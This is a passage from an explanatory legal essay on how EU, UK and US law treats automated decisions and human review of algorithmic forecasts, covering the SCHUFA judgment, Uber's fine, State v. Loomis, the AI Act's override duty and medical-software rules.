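The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable protections, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

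In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a forecast could itself be such a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, decide whom to lend to. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal referred the question to the CJEU.

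Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it significantly affects the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure", so the judges read the word broadly enough to cover calculating the chance that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was solely automated. The German court had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the judges concluded that the score significantly affected the person, even though SCHUFA itself didn't refuse anyone a loan.

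The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant couldn't make SCHUFA explain the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She might have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how the score works.

A score that lenders draw on strongly is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the applicant hasn't objected. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the scoring agency now has a duty to comply, as well as the lender. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided an exception. The German court had doubted that it did, because the law covered using a score but not producing one.

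A post on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 60 because its staff also ask about applicants' jobs. The same score may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first lender and only information when SCHUFA sends it to the second. The judges were in effect asking how much discretion lenders had in practice, so SCHUFA's argument that lenders were formally free to decide didn't help it.

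A high refusal rate doesn't prove that lenders relied on the score, since they might have refused the same people without it. The CJEU accepted the German court's finding that lenders drew strongly on the score, but did not explain how to measure that reliance in later cases.

Other companies have left people out of the decision entirely. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under Article 22. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the company's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

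The regulator said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. A review takes little time if it is a formality. If a company deactivates 10,000 drivers a year, an employee who spends two minutes approving each case needs about 330 hours, less than a fifth of a working year. Spending an hour considering each driver's side would take five or six full-time employees.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

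The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR, which the country kept after leaving the EU. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. If a decision is solely automated, significant and based on personal data, Article 22C requires that the person receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

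The new law keeps tighter restrictions on sensitive data, such as health records. In most other cases, an organisation that provides the safeguards may make a forecast binding. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

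These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a law firm's summary, distinguishes a reviewer who has the discretion to alter the decision from one who merely rubber-stamps it. Suppose an employer's software rejects one job applicant automatically and gives another a low rating, which a recruiter looks at and accepts. The first applicant has all four rights. The second has none of them if the recruiter read his application carefully, but he has then already had the human attention that the first must ask for. If she only glanced at it, the law should treat the decision as automated, but he would have to show that she only glanced. The best evidence, such as how long she spent and how often she disagrees with the software, is in the employer's records.

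The ICO's research suggests that this is a practical problem. It spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often rely solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The regulator published draft guidance in March 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. Ministers can also make regulations defining meaningful involvement for particular kinds of case.

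The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would not count if an officer could have intervened, even if that officer never does. This test covers only what people are formally able to do, unlike the general test, which comes closer to covering what they do in practice.

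### The duty to inquire

UK public authorities also have a duty that applies when a person makes the decision. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty requires authorities that rely on AI to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

The duty comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, in north-west England. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted that it could do so in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to return to the original plan.

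Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not adequately informed himself, because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court explained that authorities mainly decide for themselves how much they need to find out to meet this duty. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the standard is demanding enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational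 decision depends on that system's reliability.

Suppose a council buys a score that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent, and the seller has tested it only in another city. An official who checks a tenant's income and payment history has inquired into the case but not into the score. On Huq's argument, a council that relies heavily on the score should also find out whether the score works for its own tenants. This is more realistic than expecting each official to spot the model's errors one tenant at a time, and the council can do most of the work once for all tenants. This duty to inquire resembles Green's proposal that agencies publish evidence before they adopt an algorithm, except that a court looks at the evidence only after somebody sues.

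Huq is proposing how judges should apply the duty, and judges may disagree. But claimants already use the duty regularly, including in planning disputes, and sometimes win, according to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*. In a November 2025 lecture, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, discussed ways in which judicial review is not yet well suited to scrutinising AI.

Another legal risk arises when officials agree with a system out of habit. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, by Zerilli and colleagues, warns that officials who defer to a system may be unlawfully "fettering" their discretion (treating a choice as settled when the law requires them to make it) or improperly delegating it. On this view, an authority can break the law by letting an advisory forecast become binding in practice. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* advises local authorities that calling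 a system advisory will rarely be enough, and that what matters is whether staff's working routine encourages scrutiny or passive acceptance. Passive acceptance is hard to prove, because an official can always say that she considered the forecast and agreed.

### Risk scores in sentencing

The leading US ruling on risk scores in sentencing, *State v. Loomis* (2016), shows how easily a court can accept that explanation. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, both charges connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. The judge cited Loomis's COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check a score whose workings were secret, that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that the score wrongly took his sex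 into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. The court considered it enough that outside studies had tested the score's accuracy and that Loomis could see his own answers and results. Using sex made the score more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average. The court accepted that a sentence could raise a constitutional problem if a score were the "determinative" factor. But it found that independent factors supported Loomis's sentence, and it stressed that judges should feel free to disagree with the score. It also required reports containing the scores to include a written warning about the scores' limits.

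A judge can pass this test even if the score changed the sentence. Suppose she would have given a man four years but gives him six after seeing his high score. She explains the sentence by the seriousness of his crime and his criminal record. Those facts might support either sentence, but the score added two years without officially being determinative. His record isn't fully independent of the score, because the score uses it. The written warning may not help much, because such warnings had no significant effect on people's decisions in an experiment.

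In the SCHUFA case, the judges relied on evidence of how lenders generally treated a low score. The Wisconsin court relied on one judge's account of his own reasoning, which is much weaker evidence of the score's effect. The US Supreme Court had also relied on the difference between binding and advisory guidelines in *Booker*, its ruling on federal sentencing.

### A duty to build in an override

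The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in credit, hiring and the courts. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

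None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A credit model first sold before the deadline can generally stay on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. This gives companies a reason to sell a model early and then leave its design alone, even if they learn how to make the model easier to oversee.

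Evidence from medicine suggests that the requirement to be aware of automation bias is weak, since doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still followed planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems, because much of the bias depends on the systems' design and the setting in which people use them. A provider can add an override button and a warning, but it can't give a nurse more time or stop an insurer from giving its staff a target for agreeing with the forecast.

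### Human review in American rules

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The precautions include assessing a system's effects on civil rights, training staff and letting affected people appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

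In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using this wording to avoid the precautions. DHS decided that several tools the memo presumed to be high-impact were not, because it did not fully rely on their output. Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, gives the example of surveillance towers on the border, whose software picks out people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents to them. DHS argued that the system "merely alerts". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

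Froude has a good case on the towers. An agent who drives out can check whether the software has mistaken a cow for a person, but nobody reviews the places it didn't flag. The department also seems to have applied an easier test than the memo's, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. But Froude's further claim that nobody can act independently of an AI output once they have seen it is too strong. Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County saw the scores and still rejected many of the wrong ones. If seeing a forecast were enough to make it a principal basis, the label would also cover forecasts that hardly change anything.

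Medicare's rules for private insurers focus on what the reviewer must consider. Since 2024, an insurer has had to judge whether care is medically necessary from the patient's own circumstances, and a physician or another qualified professional must review any denial on those grounds. Official guidance from February 2024 lets insurers use an algorithm to help, but a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's nursing-home care. Since January 2025, a California law has similarly allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. A physician who signed whatever the algorithm suggested would meet the requirement for a reviewer but not the requirement to consider the patient's circumstances. The families in the nH Predict lawsuit allege something close to this.

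The rules on medical software favor advisory design most openly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration interpreted the exemption narrowly, partly because of automation bias. It excluded software for urgent decisions, which leave doctors little time for review, and software that gives one specific answer instead of several options. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on single recommendations where only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption depends on how the software works and not just on what its maker calls it, but the maker doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the basis for the recommendations.

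### Who answers when it goes wrong

Suppose a patient at the hospital with the 25% threshold has a forecast of 24%, receives no treatment and has a clot. If the forecast is binding, the doctor had no choice, so the patient's complaint is against whoever chose the model and the threshold. Whoever chose them may have a good defence, because about 24 of every 100 such patients will have clots even if the forecast is right and the threshold is sensible. If there is no good defence, a successful complaint helps everyone the rule affects. Patients' groups pressed for changes to the UK's liver score in this way, although it took years. People can hold whoever wrote a rule responsible only if they can find out who that was and what the rule says. When ICE removed "release" from its tool's recommendations, the people it detained had no easy way of knowing.

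If the forecast is advisory and the doctor really uses her discretion, she has to answer for her decision about this patient. She can't defend herself by pointing to the 24% if she saw that the patient's leg was swollen and ignored it. The people who chose the model are still responsible for giving her a good one.

If the doctor follows the forecast out of habit, everyone has an excuse. She says she followed the protocol, the hospital says it left the decision to her, and the software company says the hospital chose the threshold. The blame may then fall on the person with the least control over the system, as it did on the detective in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. An institution may prefer this arrangement because it gets nearly all the consistency of a binding rule and can blame someone else for mistakes.

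Even so, a signature helps the person affected by identifying an official whom she can ask for reasons and whose decision she can appeal. Loomis lost, but he could read what the judge had said about the scores and ask a higher court to review the decision. Officials who have had to defend a few decisions may also start reading them before signing.

Officials who see only a score can't explain what produced it. A loan officer in that position can't tell an applicant which entry in her file lowered the score, so the applicant in the SCHUFA case needed rights against the company that calculated it. A right to challenge a decision also helps only the people who use it, and the families in the nH Predict case say that very few patients appeal.

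Lawmakers could remove the incentive to call a forecast advisory by requiring the same safeguards whenever a forecast materially influences a significant decision. The applicant the recruiter rejected would then have the same four rights as the applicant the software rejected. However, it is difficult to define material influence without covering every score an official sees. Regulators could check whether decisions change sharply at the score cutoff, as Albright did with Kentucky's judges, instead of asking who signed them.
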